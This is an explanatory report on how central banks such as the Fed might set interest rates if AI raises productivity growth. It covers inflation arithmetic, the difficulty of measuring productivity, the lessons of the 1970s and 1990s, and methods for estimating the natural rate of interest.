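# How central banks could manage an AI-driven surge in productivity

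## What faster productivity growth does to prices, wages and interest rates

A central bank is the public institution that issues a country's money and sets its short-term interest rate. The Federal Reserve (the Fed) does this for the United States and the European Central Bank (ECB) for the euro area. By making borrowing cheaper or more expensive, a central bank changes how much households and firms spend, which affects prices and employment. Central banks in rich countries have learned to do this in economies that grow by roughly 2 or 3 per cent a year. Artificial intelligence (AI) may make economies grow faster, perhaps by a fraction of a percentage point or by much more. A central bank that kept using its old estimates of normal growth and normal interest rates would then set the wrong rate, causing inflation or job losses.

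### The basic terms

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output for given amounts of labour, capital and other measured inputs, so it rises with better methods and new knowledge but not with the addition of machines alone. An insurer that buys its clerks faster computers raises labour productivity. If it finds a way to settle twice as many claims with the same clerks and computers, it raises TFP too. A gain in TFP also makes capital more profitable, so firms add more of it. In the standard growth model, labour productivity eventually rises by the TFP gain divided by the labour share, the part of national income paid to workers. With a labour share of 60 per cent, an extra half point of TFP growth eventually adds about 0.8 points to labour productivity growth.

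Nominal quantities are measured in money, and real quantities are adjusted for changes in prices. Nominal GDP is total spending on what a country produces, and real GDP is the volume produced. If a worker's nominal wage rises 4 per cent while prices rise 2 per cent, the real wage, or what the pay can buy, rises about 2 per cent. The real interest rate is the nominal rate minus expected inflation, so a loan at 4 per cent has a real rate of 2 per cent if people expect 2 per cent inflation, and 6 per cent if they expect prices to fall by 2 per cent.

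Deflation is a fall in the general price level, whereas disinflation means that prices keep rising, but more slowly. The United States experienced disinflation when its inflation rate fell from 7.1 per cent in mid-2022 to 2.5 per cent in February 2024, according to Fortune (2024).

Most large central banks practise inflation targeting, in which they aim for a stated rate of consumer price inflation, usually 2 per cent. Their legal duties differ. US law gives the Fed two goals, maximum employment and stable prices. The ECB must put price stability first and may support other economic aims only where they do not conflict with it. The Bank of England has a similar ranking, and the government sets its target. The Bank of Japan has aimed for 2 per cent since 2013. The Fed is reviewing its approach. Its new chairman, Kevin Warsh, has set up five task forces, one of which is examining the inflation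 framework (Kedia, *A Reform Roadmap for the Fed’s Task Forces*, 2026). Another studies AI, and the Federal Reserve's *Productivity and Jobs* (2026) lists among its leaders the growth economist Charles I. Jones, who is on leave at the AI company Anthropic.

The policy rate is the short-term interest rate a central bank sets. The Fed's stood at 3.75 to 4.00 per cent in November 2026. Officials judge whether the policy rate is high or low by subtracting expected inflation and comparing the result with the natural rate, or r*, which is the real interest rate at which output equals potential and inflation is stable. Many officials call this the "neutral rate". Potential output is what the economy can sustain without pushing inflation up or down, and the output gap is actual output minus potential output. Nobody can observe potential output or the natural rate directly. A productivity surge changes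 both, which makes it harder for central banks to set the policy rate, even though the surge is good for living standards.

### Spending, output and prices in four growth cases

Total spending on a country's output equals the volume of that output times its average price. It follows that growth in spending is roughly real growth plus inflation. The exact version is

(1 + spending growth) = (1 + real growth) × (1 + inflation).

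Subtracting output growth from spending growth gives a good estimate of inflation only when growth rates are low. If spending grows 4 per cent and output grows 30 per cent, subtraction gives inflation of minus 26 per cent, but prices actually fall by 20 per cent (1.04 ÷ 1.30 = 0.80).

| Real growth a year | Inflation if spending grows 4% a year | Price after ten years of goods that cost 100 now, same spending growth | Spending growth needed for 2% inflation |
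|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | about 2% | 121 | about 4% |
| 3% | about 1% | 110 | about 5% |
| 6% | about −2% | 83 | about 8% |
| 30% | about −20% | 11 | about 33% |

The two policies coincide in the first row, which roughly matches conditions when central banks adopted their targets. They differ more as growth rises. Keeping inflation at 2 per cent in the last row would require total spending to double about every two and a half years.

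The identity is arithmetic, and it leaves open what causes what. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *What effect do you think an AI boom would have on inflation?*, turns it into a theory by putting money growth in the place of spending growth: over any horizon longer than a year, inflation should roughly equal growth in the money supply minus real growth, and a central bank can easily expand the money supply by 30 per cent a year. The substitution works only if money changes hands at a steady pace, which it often does not. But the comment gets the main thing right. Productivity alone does not fix the rate of inflation, because the central bank has a large influence on spending. (One wrinkle is that the identity concerns the prices of everything a country produces, while inflation targets concern what consumers buy, including imports. When the price of exported chips soars, the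 two can diverge.)

Suppose that hours worked and the labour share stay constant. If spending grows 4 per cent a year, hourly pay also grows 4 per cent in all four cases, and its purchasing power grows by 2, 3, 6 or 30 per cent. If the central bank instead holds inflation at 2 per cent, hourly pay grows by about 4, 5, 8 or 33 per cent, and its purchasing power grows by the same amounts as under steady spending growth. Workers get the same gain through lower prices or higher pay, but the choice matters because debts and many wages are fixed in money terms and do not adjust at once. AI may well change the labour share, and if income moves from wages to profits, pay will lag behind output under either policy.

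### Where the four cases come from

The 2 per cent case is recent normal growth. It is at the lower end of the 2 or 3 per cent that the economist Basil Halperin gives for the United States in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). The 3 per cent case adds one point, similar in size to the surge from information technology in the 1990s. US growth reached about 4 per cent then, by Halperin's account, but employment was also growing fast.

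elsiejang1's *A free market solution to AI benefit sharing* recounts a scenario from David Beckworth, a monetary economist at the Mercatus Center. He imagined an economy in which artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, lifts real growth to 6 per cent. He proposed that the central bank keep spending growing at about 4 per cent and let prices fall by about 2 per cent a year.

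Annual growth of 30 per cent is the usual benchmark in writing on transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Halperin describes it as roughly a tenfold increase in the growth rate. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reports that the researcher Tom Davidson used the same threshold in 2021 to define "explosive growth" of world output, and tentatively gave it a 30 per cent chance of happening this century if sufficiently advanced AI arrives.

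Most published estimates are far below that. *AI and the global economy*, a 2026 Bank for International Settlements (BIS) bulletin by Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, puts the median estimate of AI's effect on TFP growth at around 0.5 percentage points a year. That would raise growth from its normal 2 per cent to 2.5 per cent, or nearer 2.8 per cent once firms have added capital to match. The median estimate therefore falls between the first two cases.

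Forecasts of AI's effect on growth vary enormously. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) converts several of them into annual rates. The work of the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu implies about 0.12 percentage points of extra growth, and that of the bank Goldman Sachs implies 0.68. Total growth reaches 18 per cent in one AGI scenario and 30 per cent in the forecast of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher.

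The low-end estimates differ partly because they put different numbers into the same multiplication. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) multiplies the share of tasks that AI can automate (19.9 per cent) by the average productivity gain on those tasks (175.1 per cent) and by labour's share of costs (57 per cent), which gives roughly 20 per cent more productivity over a decade, or about 1.8 per cent a year. Acemoglu used a gain of 27 per cent, from early studies of call-centre and writing work, and counted only the tasks that firms would find it profitable to automate. The 20 per cent estimate rests on a projection that each year of progress in AI models cuts the time a task takes by another 8 per cent, and on the assumption that automation is profitable wherever it is possible. Early studies of weaker models seem unlikely to be a good guide to a whole decade, so Acemoglu's number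 is probably too low. A weakness of the 20 per cent estimate is that it leaves out how wages, prices and demand would respond.

Both calculations keep the list of tasks fixed and assume people still do most of them. Forecasts of 20 or 30 per cent growth do not make these assumptions. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) argues that if machines can do every valuable task, the number of workers no longer limits output, because firms can keep adding computing power to do the work. Growth could then approach the rate at which computing power accumulates, historically 20 to 30 per cent a year, though shortages of energy, grid capacity and cooling could keep it well below that.

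Economists tend to expect modest productivity growth but don't rule out much faster growth. Money and Banking's *Productivity and Employment* reports a survey that Karger and colleagues ran between October 2025 and February 2026. The median respondent expected annual productivity growth by 2050 of about 2 per cent if AI progress by 2030 was slow, 3 per cent if it was moderate and 4 per cent if it was rapid. On average, respondents gave rapid progress a 14 per cent chance, and some expected growth above 10 per cent in that case. Disagreement about how capable AI would become explained almost none of the variation in their growth forecasts for 2030, while disagreement about how a given level of capability would affect the economy explained about fifty times as much. So a central bank cannot forecast growth from AI progress alone, and planning for several growth scenarios is safer than picking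 one.

### Why a surge can push inflation down or up

Faster productivity growth puts downward pressure on prices by lowering firms' costs. When workers produce more per hour, each unit of output needs less labour, and competing firms pass some of the saving on in lower prices.

The upward pressure on inflation comes from spending that rises before output does. Companies building data centres are already bidding for chips, electricity and copper. Rugaber (2026), in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*, reported that US smartphone prices rose in October 2026 at the fastest pace on record. Shareholders who feel richer also spend more. Firms that adopt AI have to reorganise, retrain staff and rebuild their data systems, which can raise their costs for a while, as Liberty Street Economics' *AI’s Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026) points out. Because inflation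 is roughly spending growth minus output growth, a boom that lifts spending growth to 6 per cent while output still grows 2 per cent gives inflation of about 4 per cent. If output growth later reaches 6 per cent and spending growth is unchanged, inflation falls to zero.

Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, described the same sequence in November 2026. He said the AI buildout was already raising demand and inflation, while productivity gains might lower prices only "in the future" (Schneider, *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*, 2026).

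The strength of each push depends heavily on what people expect. Musalem's *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality* (2026) distinguishes a brief rise in productivity growth from a lasting one. After a brief rise, cost savings tend to dominate and inflation falls. If the rise lasts, households and firms expect higher incomes for years, and their extra spending can outweigh the cost savings. Austan Goolsbee, president of the Chicago Fed, has stressed that few people foresaw the productivity boom of the 1990s, whereas most now expect one from AI, so investment comes early (Kenan Institute, *Balancing Growth and Inflation in an AI-Fueled Economy*, 2026). Aldasoro and colleagues reach a similar result from standard economic models, in which an AI boom tends to raise inflation. The effect shrinks or reverses if productivity beats expectations or if households cut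 spending because they fear for their jobs.

People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save today, and firms that expect high returns want to borrow more. Both raise the natural rate of interest. The rise is temporary if AI lifts output once to a higher level, and permanent if it makes the economy grow faster for good. Jefferson concluded that interest rates could end up higher even if inflation declines, whereas Warsh had earlier suggested that AI would let the economy grow without worsening inflation and so allow the Fed to cut rates. Warsh's argument concerns inflation and Jefferson's concerns the natural rate, and a policy rate has to reflect both. AI could also push the natural rate down if it moves income from workers to wealthier people who save more of it, since this would increase the supply of savings.

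### The decisions a central bank faces

A central bank that may be facing such a surge has to settle a series of matters, and most of the answers depend on earlier ones:

1. Whether output is growing because the economy can produce more, or only because people are spending more.
2. How far the natural rate has moved, and for how long.
3. Where to set the policy rate while spending runs ahead of supply, and how quickly to change it once the extra supply arrives.
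4. How to support jobs and spending if income moves from wages to the owners of capital, and how much of that task to leave to governments.
5. Whether falling prices would do harm, given what happened in earlier deflations.
6. What to hold steady: consumer prices, wages or total spending.
7. How to restrain a boom in credit and share prices when lenders and investors are betting on growth that may not come.
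8. What to do about private and public debts that borrowers took on when they expected different growth, inflation and interest rates.
9. How to keep the currency stable when some countries gain far more from AI than others.
10. Which failures to guard against first, because the remedy for one can bring on another.

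## Telling a productivity surge from a boom in demand

When output grows unusually fast, a central bank has to work out whether the economy can now produce more or whether people are only spending more. Raising interest rates in response to a real gain in capacity would put people out of work for no benefit, while leaving rates alone in a spending boom would let inflation rise. Output per hour is the obvious measure to check, but the official figures are noisy and are revised after publication, and the measure can rise for several years without any lasting improvement in its trend.

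### How statisticians measure output per hour

Statisticians calculate productivity by adjusting what households and firms spend and earn for inflation, using a price index, and dividing by hours worked. Klein (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Rates*, points out that all three series are prone to error and revision. An error in any of them distorts measured productivity. If the price index overstates inflation by one percentage point, measured productivity growth is one point too low.

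Revisions to productivity figures can be large compared with the changes in growth that matter to central banks. In August 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that productivity had grown at an annual rate of 1.4 per cent in the second quarter, and it repeated the figure in September, according to Newsroom America. By November the figure was 2.1 per cent, going by 24/7 Wall St.'s *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts* (2026).

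Noise also makes small changes in trend growth slow to detect, including the modest surges that most economists expect. Suppose that quarterly growth, at an annual rate, typically differs from its trend by 3 percentage points. The average of n quarters then has a typical error of 3/√n points, and a change in trend is clear only if it is about twice that size. A rise in trend growth from 2 to 3 per cent would take 36 quarters, or nine years, to detect. A rise to 6 per cent would take three quarters, and a rise to 30 per cent would be obvious in one.

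A real rise in output per hour may not be a new trend. When firms give each worker more equipment, output per hour rises, but its growth slows again when investment slows. Early in a recovery, output per hour jumps because the staff whom firms kept on through the slump have more to do. Laying off less productive workers can also raise the average. If eight workers each produce $60 an hour and two each produce $20, the average is $52. Dismissing the two raises it to $60, a gain of 15 per cent, although total output has fallen. Something like this happened in the pandemic, when many low-paid service workers lost their jobs. The Chicago Fed's *The AI Revolution and Monetary Policy* (2026) shows US productivity growth peaking near 7 per cent in 2020–21 and then dropping to about −2 per cent in early 2022.

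Economists at the San Francisco Fed try to remove these effects. As Klein explains, they start from output growth and subtract the contributions of hours, capital, workforce quality and the business cycle. The remainder, called "utilisation-adjusted" TFP, is their estimate of growth from better technology and methods. It is a better guide to innovation than output per hour, but it also includes any errors in the contributions they subtract.

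### The US record since 2023

US output per hour grew about 2.5 per cent a year from 2023 to mid-2026, compared with 1.1 per cent from 2011 to 2019, according to the Chicago Fed. In the newest release, Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent, while unit labour costs, or pay per unit of output, fell at a rate of 0.7 per cent. But over the whole year to the third quarter, productivity rose 2.1 per cent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

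How strong this growth looks depends on the baseline. Klein puts productivity growth at about 2 per cent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, only slightly above the 2004–19 trend. That baseline starts while the information-technology boom was still lifting productivity, whereas the Chicago Fed's starts after the boom had faded. Productivity also fell in 2022, so part of the average growth in 2023–26 may be a recovery from that drop.

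Staff at the St Louis Fed used a model in which productivity alternates between spells of fast and slow growth. The bank's president, Alberto Musalem, said in May that they put the probability of a fast spell at 25 per cent in the first quarter of 2026. The two stronger quarters since then would presumably raise that estimate.

AI's share of the acceleration is also in dispute. The extra 1.4 points a year add up to a little over 4 per cent in three years. St Louis Fed researchers asked workers how many hours generative AI saved them, and estimated that it may have raised labour productivity by as much as 1.3 per cent in the three years after ChatGPT appeared, Gulf Times reported in late 2025. On those figures, AI accounts for at most about a third of the acceleration. The true share could be lower, because workers do not always use the time they save to produce more. It could also have grown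 in the year since.

The timing is evidence against a larger role for AI. Money and Banking notes that productivity picked up after 2023, before the boom in AI investment, so the new data centres came too late to have caused the increase. Musalem thinks the main source is more likely to be firms' spending on many kinds of automation in response to rising costs. However, productivity has risen more in the occupations and industries that use AI more. This correlation doesn't establish that AI caused the gains, because the fast adopters may have been improving anyway.

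Large productivity gains in some industries can also add up to only a small gain for the whole economy. If AI makes legal documents very cheap but clients want only a few more of them, workers move into jobs such as care work, where output per hour rises slowly. Economists call this the Baumol effect.

### Why real gains can be late to appear

*Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* considers four explanations for weak productivity growth despite impressive technology: the hopes for the technology may be false, the statistics may miss the gains, a few firms may capture the gains at others' expense, or the gains may take time to arrive. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson developed the last explanation into the productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity dips before it rises.

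The dip comes from investment that statisticians mostly do not count. For example, a firm whose 100 workers produce 100 units an hour might move five of them to retraining staff and redesigning the work around AI. Output falls to 95 units for the same hours worked, so measured productivity drops 5 per cent, even though the five workers are building something valuable. Once they return to their old jobs, the redesigned firm produces 110 units an hour. Measured productivity then rises 16 per cent (110 ÷ 95), while the true gain over the starting point is 10 per cent.

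So the official figures understate a surge at first and may overstate it later. A central bank could be too pessimistic in the early years and then mistake the rebound for the new trend. The J-curve is hard to disprove while under way, because weak figures would appear both if the technology's benefits were still to come and if it did not work. Falling unit costs at the firms that adopted AI first would be better evidence than the national average.

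### When price indices fall behind

Statisticians measure inflation by tracking the prices of a list of products, each weighted by its share of spending. This works well for products that rarely change, such as bread, but when a product changes every few months, they have to judge how much of any price difference reflects better quality. If a subscription stays at $20 a month while the service becomes twice as useful, an index that ignores quality shows no change. Statisticians also tend to add new products to the list late, after the steepest drops in price. A free service may add nothing to measured output.

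The weights cause trouble of their own. Suppose AI services halve in price over a year while everything else rises 4 per cent. If AI services make up half of spending, the price level falls 23 per cent. If the index still uses weights from a time when they made up a tenth, it falls by only 1 per cent. (The error can go the other way. When a product gets so cheap that people spend a smaller share of their income on it, old weights exaggerate the fall.)

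Statisticians calculate real output by dividing spending by a price index, so they underestimate growth if the index misses price falls. Suppose spending grows 4 per cent a year. In the case of 6 per cent growth, true inflation is about −2 per cent. If the index overstates inflation by one point, measured inflation is −1 per cent and measured growth is 5 per cent, so the surge is still clearly visible. In the case of 30 per cent growth, true inflation is −20 per cent, and if the index captures only half of that fall, measured growth is about 16 per cent.

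A central bank with an inflation target would then set policy much tighter than it believed. If the index overstates inflation by 10 points in the 30 per cent case, prices would actually fall 8 per cent a year when measured inflation is at the bank's 2 per cent target. Total spending would grow 20 per cent a year, but true inflation of 2 per cent would require 33 per cent.

### The misjudgement of the 1970s

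Reed College's *Information Technology and Productivity* recounts that US productivity growth slowed considerably after about 1973 and stayed slow for some two decades. Fed officials did not recognize the slowdown at the time and overestimated how much the economy could produce, so they kept policy loose to use up slack that did not exist. The economist Athanasios Orphanides later compared the estimates officials had at the time with the revised ones, and concluded that the overestimate of capacity was the main underlying cause of high inflation in the 1970s.

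A small error about trend growth builds up in this way. Suppose potential output really grows 2 per cent a year and the central bank believes it grows 3 per cent. Actual output grows 2 per cent. After three years the bank thinks potential has risen by 9.3 per cent when it has risen by 6.1, so it sees output about 3 per cent below potential although there is no gap. A Taylor rule is a formula that sets the policy rate from the natural rate, inflation and the output gap:

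policy rate = natural rate + inflation + ½ (inflation − target) + ½ (output gap)

If the bank's policy rule puts a weight of one half on the output gap, the error lowers the policy rate by 1.5 percentage points. With a natural rate of 1 per cent and inflation at its 2 per cent target, the bank sets the rate at 1.5 per cent when it should be 3 per cent.

A bank that misses a surge from 2 to 3 per cent makes the opposite mistake and sets 4.5 per cent. Faster growth leaves less time to notice. Growth of 6 per cent that goes unrecognised for one year misstates the gap by about 4 per cent and the rate by 2 points. At 30 per cent, a single quarter's delay misstates the gap by 6 per cent and the rate by 3 points. (These sums hold the natural rate fixed. A surge that people expect to last would probably raise it, which would offset part of the error.)

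Bad estimates cannot fully explain the inflation of the 1970s, since officials could see inflation directly. Musalem adds that they blamed it on oil prices and other forces outside their control. Ending the inflation took a severe recession under Fed chairman Paul Volcker, and interest rates stayed high long after inflation began to fall because the public no longer trusted the Fed.

Estimates of the output gap are still unreliable. Money and Banking compares first estimates with current ones for 111 quarters from 1993 to 2026 and finds an average revision of 1.2 percentage points. In 21 of those quarters, the first estimate had the wrong sign. The errors also persist. From 2002 to 2014, every first estimate showed more slack than current estimates do, by 1.5 points on average. Orphanides found that officials could measure the change in the gap about ten times more accurately than its level.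 That is one reason to give the level less weight when trend growth may be changing.

### Alan Greenspan's judgement in 1996

In the mid-1990s the official data showed no surge in productivity, but Fed Chairman Alan Greenspan argued that one must be under way. According to the Chicago Fed, he pointed to strong profits, falling unemployment, rising wages and falling inflation. Wages that rise faster than prices normally squeeze profits, so if profits are growing too, workers must be more productive.

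The reasoning follows from the definition of the labour share, which is the real wage divided by output per hour:

productivity growth ≈ wage growth − inflation − growth in the labour share

Suppose wages rise 4 per cent a year, prices rise 2 per cent and the labour share shrinks by 1 per cent because profits are growing faster than pay. Productivity must then be growing by about 3 per cent. If the official figure is 1 per cent, at least one of the official series is wrong. Errors in measuring wages, prices and profits can still distort this calculation, but it gives the central bank a second estimate from partly different data.

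Greenspan argued against raising rates on this basis, and by the late 1990s the productivity data had confirmed his view, but it was still unclear how much of the surge would last. Basu, Fernald and Shapiro asked whether the surge came from new technology, good luck or the extra effort and investment that accompany a boom, and warned that a definitive answer would take time.

People who cite the episode as a case for low interest rates tend to leave out how high the Fed kept them. According to Musalem, it held the policy rate above 5 per cent while underlying inflation fell from around 3 per cent towards 2, so the real rate stayed above 3 per cent. The Fed cut rates in 1998 because of a financial crisis that had spread from Asia to Russia and Brazil and brought down the US hedge fund LTCM. It began raising them less than a year later, and did so six times in 1999 and 2000 as the economy overheated.

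Economists and officials draw different lessons from this. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in late 2025 that Greenspan could easily have killed the internet boom by tightening policy sharply, and that the next Fed chief should keep an open mind too. Musalem replies that Greenspan benefited from conditions that are missing today, including shrinking budget deficits, expanding world trade and a deep recession in Asia that lowered commodity prices. Austan Goolsbee separates the mid-1990s, when the productivity surge surprised people, from the end of the decade, when they expected it and spent accordingly. The Chicago Fed's simulations support that distinction. Klein fears that a central bank that welcomes a boom too warmly will turn it into a bubble. Larry Meyer and Al Broaddus, who were at the Fed at the time, were already stressing that faster productivity growth raises real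 interest rates.

The record supports a narrower lesson than Bessent's. Greenspan's judgement that productivity was surging, which the statistics had missed, was a good reason not to raise rates. It provides little support for cutting them, and he did not cut them on those grounds. One correct call also doesn't show that the method is reliable.

His test also gives a less comforting result in 2026. Productivity growth of 3.6 per cent with unit labour costs falling 0.7 per cent implies that hourly pay rose at a rate of about 2.9 per cent, so labour costs were not driving inflation. But Greenspan's case depended on falling inflation, and inflation is now above target and accelerated in October, as Rugaber reported. It must have another source, such as wider profit margins or more expensive chips and electricity.

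### Signs that separate supply from demand

Extra demand raises both output and prices, while extra supply raises output but lowers prices, or at least slows their rise. The table applies this to figures that a central bank can check every month or quarter.

| Sign | If capacity is growing | If only spending is growing | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit labour costs | Flat or falling while pay rises | Rising as firms compete for workers | They often fall early in an ordinary recovery |
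| Profit margins | Wide while prices rise slowly or fall | Wide because prices are rising faster than costs | Firms with few competitors may keep the gains |
| Prices of chips and power | Falling as new plants open | Rising as buyers outbid one another | Chips may stay expensive if AI makes each one more useful |
| Hiring | Output grows much faster than hours worked | Hours, overtime and vacancies rise with output | Hiring was also strong in the 1990s surge, and layoffs can raise output per hour |
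| Imports | Home producers meet most of the extra demand | Imports jump as home capacity runs short | Imported data-centre equipment adds to supply later |

In the United States, unit labour costs suggest that capacity is growing, while rising prices for chips, electricity, copper and smartphones suggest excess demand. Both can be happening at once, because some firms are producing more per hour while others are still building. Money and Banking estimates that AI-related investment was adding about one percentage point to GDP growth by early 2026. Much of what that investment pays for is not yet producing anything.

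The table omits the unemployment rate because it may do little to distinguish a productivity surge from a boom in demand. In the Karger survey, economists expected about the same unemployment under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, but bigger differences in the share of working hours in which people use AI.

### What the Fed's task force and vice chair add

On 16 November 2026 Kevin Warsh opened a San Francisco conference of the Productivity and Jobs Task Force, the Fed group that studies AI, with three scenarios. Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026) describes them as illustrations, not forecasts. In one, growth stays above its long-run average and the country stays close to full employment. In another, growth is just as lasting but automation raises unemployment. In the third, AI investments disappoint, share prices fall and the economy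 slows.

None of the three is a boom in which spending grows faster than supply and inflation rises, although several of Warsh's colleagues think such a boom is happening now. Warsh had acknowledged the possibility in the summer, when he described a "race" between efficiency gains and business spending. *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy* (Brown, 2026) reports that technology executives at the conference also described major productivity gains. The Fed can hear such accounts before it sees the statistics, but many of these executives sell AI or invest in it, and gains at their companies may not be typical.

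Jefferson (2026) was more cautious about timing in *New technology, old questions*, a speech he gave three days earlier. He expected AI to increase productive capacity "substantially but gradually", as EconoTimes' *Jefferson Says AI Investment Is Adding to U.S. Inflation Pressure* (2026) reports, and called the size and timing of the gains uncertain. A gradual increase takes longer to show in the data, so if he is right, the Fed will be setting rates for years without statistical proof either way.

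Money and Banking proposes that the task force say in advance what evidence would change the Fed's mind, and report on that evidence at fixed dates. It also wants the Fed to publish each new estimate of potential output and the natural rate alongside the errors in its past estimates. Both steps would make it harder for officials to pick whichever indicator suits the rate they already favour. Some of the data already exist. The St Louis Fed estimated that workers used AI for between 1.3 and 5.4 per cent of working hours in late 2024, and experts expect about 18 per cent by 2030. The Census Bureau surveys 1.2 million businesses about AI every two weeks. But nobody can yet link a firm's use of AI to its prices, staffing and output, and the Fed would need that link to tell whether AI is adding to supply.

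## Estimating the natural rate of interest

Once a central bank concludes that productivity growth has risen, it has to estimate the natural rate of interest for the faster-growing economy. The natural rate enters the Taylor rule one for one, so a bank that follows the rule and puts the natural rate at 1 per cent when it is really 4 per cent sets its policy rate 3 percentage points too low, even if it measures inflation and the output gap perfectly. Economists can calculate the natural rate from a theory of saving, infer it from how output and inflation have responded to past interest rates, or read it from bond yields. For the United States today, these methods give estimates from about 0.5 to 5 per cent.

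### The Ramsey formula

The theory goes back to the British mathematician Frank Ramsey. It looks for the interest rate at which a household wants neither to borrow more nor to lend more. Two things make people reluctant to lend. They are impatient, so they would rather have something now than next year. And if they expect to be richer next year, an extra dollar will be worth less to them then. The interest rate has to make up for both:

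real interest rate = impatience + aversion to uneven consumption × growth of consumption per head

In symbols, this is r = ρ + γg. To derive it, suppose that an extra dollar is worth c^−γ to a household that consumes c. If γ is 1, consuming 1 per cent more makes an extra dollar worth about 1 per cent less. If γ is 2, it makes the dollar worth about 2 per cent less. The household is content when a dollar today is worth as much to it as 1 + r dollars next year, discounted for impatience:

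c₀^−γ = (1 + r) ÷ (1 + ρ) × c₁^−γ

Since consumption grows at rate g, c₁ equals (1 + g) × c₀. Substituting this gives 1 + r = (1 + ρ)(1 + g)^γ, or roughly r = ρ + γg. At any lower rate, households would all try to borrow against their future income, and their competition for loans would push the rate up.

The table assumes impatience of 1 per cent, a constant population, and consumption that grows as fast as output.

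| Real growth a year | Natural rate if aversion is 1 | Natural rate if aversion is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 5% |
| 3% | 4% | 7% |
| 6% | 7% | 13% |
| 30% | 31% | 61% |

(The simple sum becomes inaccurate at very high growth. With annual compounding, the last figure would be 71 per cent.)

Economists do not agree on the right value for aversion, which strongly affects the results. If growth rises from 2 to 6 per cent, the natural rate rises by 4 percentage points in one column and 8 in the other. The formula also gives rates that are too high for ordinary times, at 3 or 5 per cent, whereas most models put the US natural rate below 2 per cent. It is therefore more useful for judging how far the rate might move than for estimating its level.

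One reason for the high figures is that the formula ignores uncertainty. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, use a longer version, which for a one-year loan comes to

r = ρ + γg − ½γ²σ² + δ

Here σ is the standard deviation of growth, which measures how uncertain people are about it, and δ is the yearly chance that savings become worthless because AI has either killed everyone or made everything abundant. Uncertainty lowers the rate because people save more as a precaution. With an aversion of 2, a standard deviation of 2 points lowers the rate by less than a tenth of a point, but one of 10 points lowers it by 2 points.

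Even the longer formula describes a single typical household and leaves out government borrowing, foreign savers and the extra price that investors will pay for a safe asset. Putting GDP growth into the formula can also give too high a rate during an investment boom, because consumption grows more slowly than GDP if data centres absorb much of the extra output.

### How the Laubach–Williams models work

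Central banks more often infer the natural rate from the economy's behaviour. If spending slows and inflation falls while the real interest rate is 2 per cent, the natural rate is probably below 2 per cent, but if the economy booms, the natural rate is probably higher. Thomas Laubach and John Williams turned this reasoning into a statistical model in 2003, and the New York Fed publishes new estimates every quarter. The New York Fed's *Measuring the Natural Rate of Interest* explains that the model uses data on real GDP, inflation and the Fed's policy rate. A later version, the Holston–Laubach–Williams model, also covers Canada and the euro area.

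In simplified form, the model has three equations:

output gap = a × last quarter's output gap − b × (real interest rate − natural rate)

inflation = past inflation + k × output gap

natural rate = c × trend growth + other influences

The modellers estimate a, b, c and k from past data. Each quarter, the calculation then runs as follows:

1. Start from the previous quarter's estimates of potential output, trend growth and the natural rate.
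2. Use them, together with the real interest rate, to predict output and inflation.
3. Compare the predictions with the published figures.
4. Divide any surprise between potential output, trend growth, the other influences and random noise, according to how much each has varied in the past.

If output is higher than predicted and inflation is lower, the model attributes most of the surprise to potential output and some to trend growth, which raises the estimated natural rate a little. If output and inflation are both higher than predicted, demand must be stronger than the model allowed for, so the estimate of the "other influences" rises and raises the estimated natural rate.

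All this assumes that the old relationships still hold. *Artificial intelligence and monetary policy* (Lenzu, 2026) argues that AI may change how strongly inflation responds to the output gap, for instance because firms that forecast demand better can expand production without bottlenecks. Inflation would then stay low in a boom, and a model with the old value of k would overestimate the economy's capacity.

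### Current estimates and their errors

The Laubach–Williams model put the US natural rate at 1.65 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, up from 1.36 per cent in early 2025, according to Reuters' *Bond selloff is likely amplified by obscure economic rate* (2026). The Holston version of the model estimated it at just under 1 per cent for the end of 2025. At that time, yields on inflation-linked government bonds implied a real rate of a little over 3 per cent for 2035–45, as the St. Louis Fed's *Comparing the FOMC’s Estimate of R-Star with Alternative Estimates* shows.

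The uncertainty around each estimate is also large. Using a model of global interest rates, New York Fed economists (Liberty Street Economics, 2026) estimate that the US natural rate was about 0.5 per cent at the end of 2024, with a 68 per cent chance that it lay between about −0.5 and a little over 1. A 95 per cent band would be roughly twice as wide. The median forecast is that AI will add 0.5 to 0.8 points to growth, which would raise the natural rate by 0.5 to 1.6 points on the Ramsey formula. A surge of that size could therefore change the natural rate by less than the models can reliably measure.

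Estimates of the natural rate for past years also change as new data arrive, so a chart of its history includes information that officials didn't have at the time. In Liberty Street Economics, Williams and Sophia Cho rebuilt past estimates using the data then available. MNI's *R-Star Likely Rose Post-Pandemic* reports that, by these estimates, the natural rate rose by only a quarter to half a point between 2019 and 2024. Other methods show a rise of about a full point.

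Different estimates of the natural rate can lead to opposite judgements about policy. In August 2026 the Fed's policy rate was 3.50 to 3.75 per cent. Vasco Cúrdia's *Assessing a Medium-Run Natural Rate of Interest* (San Francisco Fed, 2026) put the natural rate at about 1.5 per cent. The policy rate minus inflation of 3 per cent was lower than that, so the paper concluded that policy was somewhat loose. But Fed policymakers' long-run estimates implied that the policy rate was about half a point above neutral, according to Kitco's *One neutral rate estimate suggests Fed's policy stance is accommodative, paper says* (2026).

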